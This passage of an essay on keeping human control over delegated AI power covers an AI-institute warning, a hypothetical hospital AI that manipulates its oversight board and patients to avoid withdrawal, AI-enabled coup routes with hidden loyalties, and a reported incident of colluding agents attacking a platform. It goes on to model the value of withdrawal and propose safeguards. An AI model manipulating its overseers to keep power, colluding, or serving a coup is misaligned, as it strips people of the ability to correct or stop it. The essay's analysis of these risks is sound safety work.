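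On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read a committee of MPs part of a letter from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to David Lynch's Press Association report, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, they warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that the current generation of models could build later ones without human involvement.

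The institute tests advanced models but doesn't sell them, so its warning deserves more weight than a company's. The warning is still a judgement about what could happen, not a finding that people have lost control of anything. Burnham's response slightly supports the critics, because he called for internationally recognised limits and promised that Britain would pursue them when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. So far, the government has mostly promised action rather than taken it.

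Other evidence suggests there is still time. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI now writes most of the new code at several leading companies, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but the briefing predates the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

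### Persuading the people who could withdraw it

A machine that could convince people to keep it would not have to make itself indispensable. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that would help a machine gain power. With this ability, it could recruit human supporters, talk its guards into releasing it, and persuade states to adopt its plans.

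Suppose a city lets a machine run its hospitals, and a board of five can end the arrangement. The machine writes the board's briefings and answers its questions. Over the years it learns which member worries about cost and which has a sick parent. When a doctor complains, it gives each member the reply most likely to satisfy them. If the board still decides to end the arrangement, the machine can appeal to patients, who are used to it and fear the disruption.

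To keep its power through persuasion, a machine must have an aim that staying in power would serve, and it must be able to persuade well-informed people over a long period. It must also be able to reach them, as a machine already in office could. Finally, there must be nobody else who is equally convincing and has an interest in contradicting it.

There is little evidence about how well an AI could persuade the few people able to shut it down. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in five typed conversations with volunteers who had promised not to release it, and three of them did. He never published what he said, and the volunteers risked only money. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person and introduced it to a lawyer, although LaMDA was weak by today's standards. Google dismissed him and kept control of the chatbot.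 The persuasion experiments show that AI can out-argue champion debaters in a single typed conversation, but nobody has tested whether it could talk trained officials out of a shutdown.

Public protest has already delayed the withdrawal of an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. The delay lasted only about six months, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many more people would object to the withdrawal of a machine that paid their pensions, and they would have better reasons.

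The critics' best answer is that rival systems would check one another. If the hospital machine misled the board, a member could use another company's model to examine the figures, and it could read 10,000 pages as quickly as the first had written them. Courts rely on the same idea when they let each side challenge the other's witnesses. A rival model would help a great deal if it had access to the original records and no reason to go along with the first machine.

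But rivalry doesn't guarantee that. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutional AI* that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion when they interact. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes an independent review of an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation communicated without permission, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on another company's platform.

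Competing systems can also fail to protect people. Two companies' machines may compete to run a hospital with fewer staff. This competition limits how much power either company gains over the other, but both weaken the nurses' position.

### Capture by people with obedient machines

Neither dependence nor persuasion needs a human villain. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are concerned with people who would use AI to seize power for themselves, which was Wiener's more immediate fear in 1950. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try. The route runs like this:

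1. AI systems overtake the best human experts in skills that matter for seizing power, such as planning, weapons development and hacking.
2. A few people gain control of these systems. They may have the only access to them, order them to be loyal to one leader, or have someone build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
3. The systems take over work that soldiers, police and civil servants used to do.
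4. The leader gives an illegal order, and no human being is left in a position to block it by refusing.

The third step removes the need for human subordinates. Even dictators rely on them today, according to a summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens blocked their way, many soldiers were slow to act, and within hours lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited that outcome partly to the troops' half-hearted performance. Machines that carried out the order at once could have closed the building before the vote.

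Wiblin (2025), in *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, outlines three forms of coup that Davidson distinguishes. Plotters could subvert an existing military, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. The last would be the hardest to recognise, because each step might be lawful.

This route also depends on large assumptions. Machines would have to replace people in physical work as well as office work, because someone has to guard buildings, repair drones and arrest opponents. The plotters would need a clear lead over everyone else and would have to hide the plan from their own engineers. Several companies and at least two countries build advanced models, and armies still consist mostly of people. There is no public evidence that anyone has hidden such a loyalty in a major model. These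 are strong reasons to think such a coup is not imminent, but they could weaken quickly if one project pulled ahead or a government automated its army.

Obedience protects people against a machine with bad aims, but it also makes the machine useful to a coup leader. A machine that refuses unlawful orders is harder for plotters to use, but it may also be harder to correct, because it might wrongly decide that a lawful order to shut down was unlawful. Designers could reduce this conflict by letting the machine refuse to act but never letting it resist being stopped. If it refused to occupy a parliament, plotters might be able to turn it off, but they would still need a replacement to carry out the order.

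People who used AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the plotters would have to trust their machines with the takeover and could not easily use people to supervise them, so badly aligned systems could very easily take power for themselves.

### What the ability to withdraw is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on being able to stop. A government is deciding whether to hand a service to a machine for 20 years. A trustworthy system would bring 10 units of benefit a year, and a bad one would cost 30 a year. Let p be the chance that the system is bad. If the delegation is permanent, its expected value is

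(1 − p) × 200 − p × 600 = 200 − 800p,

which is positive only if p is below 25 per cent. If people can recognise a bad system and withdraw after two years, the bad system costs only 60, and the expected value is

(1 − p) × 200 − p × 60 = 200 − 260p,

which is positive until p reaches about 77 per cent.

Suppose a bad system has a chance q of persuading people to let it keep its power for all 20 years. Delegation is then worthwhile only if p is below 200 / (260 + 540q).

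| What happens if the system is bad | Expected loss | Delegation pays if the chance of a bad system is below |
|---|---|---|
| People withdraw after two years | 60 | 77% |
| People withdraw after ten years | 300 | 40% |
| It has an even chance of talking them out of withdrawing after two years | 330 | 38% |
| It always talks them out of withdrawing | 600 | 25% |

If a machine can always talk people out of taking back the power they gave it, that power becomes permanent in practice, even though people still have the legal right to withdraw it. Losing the skills to replace the machine would have the same effect, as would a coup.

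The 77 per cent figure is not a recommendation, because an average doesn't show who gets hurt, and no sensible government would hand over its hospitals at those odds. The calculation also assumes that a bad system can be detected within two years. A system that waited for final power before misbehaving would pass a single review at two years, so people need to be able to withdraw in every later year as well.

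People could also remove a good system by mistake, perhaps after a scare in the press. In the example, removing a good system after two years loses 180 units, while keeping a bad one loses another 540. People who are unsure should therefore remove the system if they think there is more than a 25 per cent chance that it is bad. They can also reinstate a good system later, but if they wait, they may be unable to remove a bad one.

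Keeping the option to withdraw costs money. If retaining trained staff and a second supplier costs 1 unit a year while the machine runs, a good system brings 180 units over 20 years, and a bad one loses 62 before people withdraw. The precaution is better than permanent delegation whenever the chance of a bad system is above about 3.6 per cent. Someone who is already almost certain that a machine is good can therefore reasonably think such precautions wasteful. But present tests of a machine's aims do not justify that much certainty about one that controls vital functions.

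### Safeguards

Delegated power should end on a fixed date unless people renew it, and the voting rule greatly affects how easily a machine could keep that power. Suppose the hospital machine has a 30 per cent chance of winning over each of the five board members, independently of the others. If ending its power takes a unanimous vote, the machine needs only one ally and has an 83 per cent chance of staying. If a majority can end it, the chance is 16 per cent. If its power lapses unless all five vote to renew it, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. That last rule would also let one stubborn member remove an excellent machine, so requiring four votes to renew might be a better compromise. The term should be short enough that staff still remember how to do the work when it ends.

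Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If each of three systems has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are faulty is 2.8 per cent. If a fault in one always appears in the other two, that chance is 10 per cent. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true figure is probably between the two. Even if the systems are only partly independent, a city can switch off one while the others keep the hospitals open.

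People also need to keep doing some of the work themselves. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, because it worried that heavy use of automation was eroding their skills. A benefits agency could have its staff decide one claim in twenty without the system, which would also help check the system for errors. It could also run the whole office without the system for a week each year. Yao argues that keeping a few experts would not be enough, because the people affected by decisions also need usable ways to question and change those decisions.

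A machine should not campaign for its own power. It could publish its record and answer questions from an independent body, which would check the answers and present the public with the case for and against renewing the machine's power. The machine would not be allowed to contact voters individually, choose which critics they hear, or influence the budgets and careers of the officials who supervise it. If it takes part in a debate, its replies should be about as short and slow as a person's, since those limits were enough to remove AI's lead over expert debaters.

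Such limits would keep little useful information from the public. If shutting the machine down in January would endanger patients, the machine could tell the independent body, which could check the claim and publish it. A harder problem is that the machine's owners and everyone who profits from it would keep arguing for it, and a democracy cannot forbid them to. It can require them to disclose their spending, and it can pay someone to argue the other side.

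A head of government could abolish the board, so preventing capture requires further measures. Davidson and colleagues propose rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and wider access to the most advanced systems so that no small group has them to itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that countries may want their adversaries to keep weapons under human control, because fully automated forces would be more dangerous to everyone. A state could likewise keep its own police and army under human control by requiring several people in separate chains of command to approve any use of force against its citizens.

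Some people who do not expect disaster also support such rules. *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the fear about AI improving itself is exaggerated. It still calls for laws that keep people in practical control of AI companies and other institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes checks and balances among the people, the state, businesses and AI systems, with the systems treated as a separate centre of power.

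Kulveit and colleagues warn that anyone who restricts AI alone may lose out to competitors who don't, so some restrictions need international agreement. This is a serious problem for armies and exporters, but much less so for courts, benefits offices and most hospitals, which have no foreign rivals that could replace them. A country can have its judges and caseworkers decide enough cases to keep their skills without waiting for other countries to agree, though it will pay somewhat more for those services.
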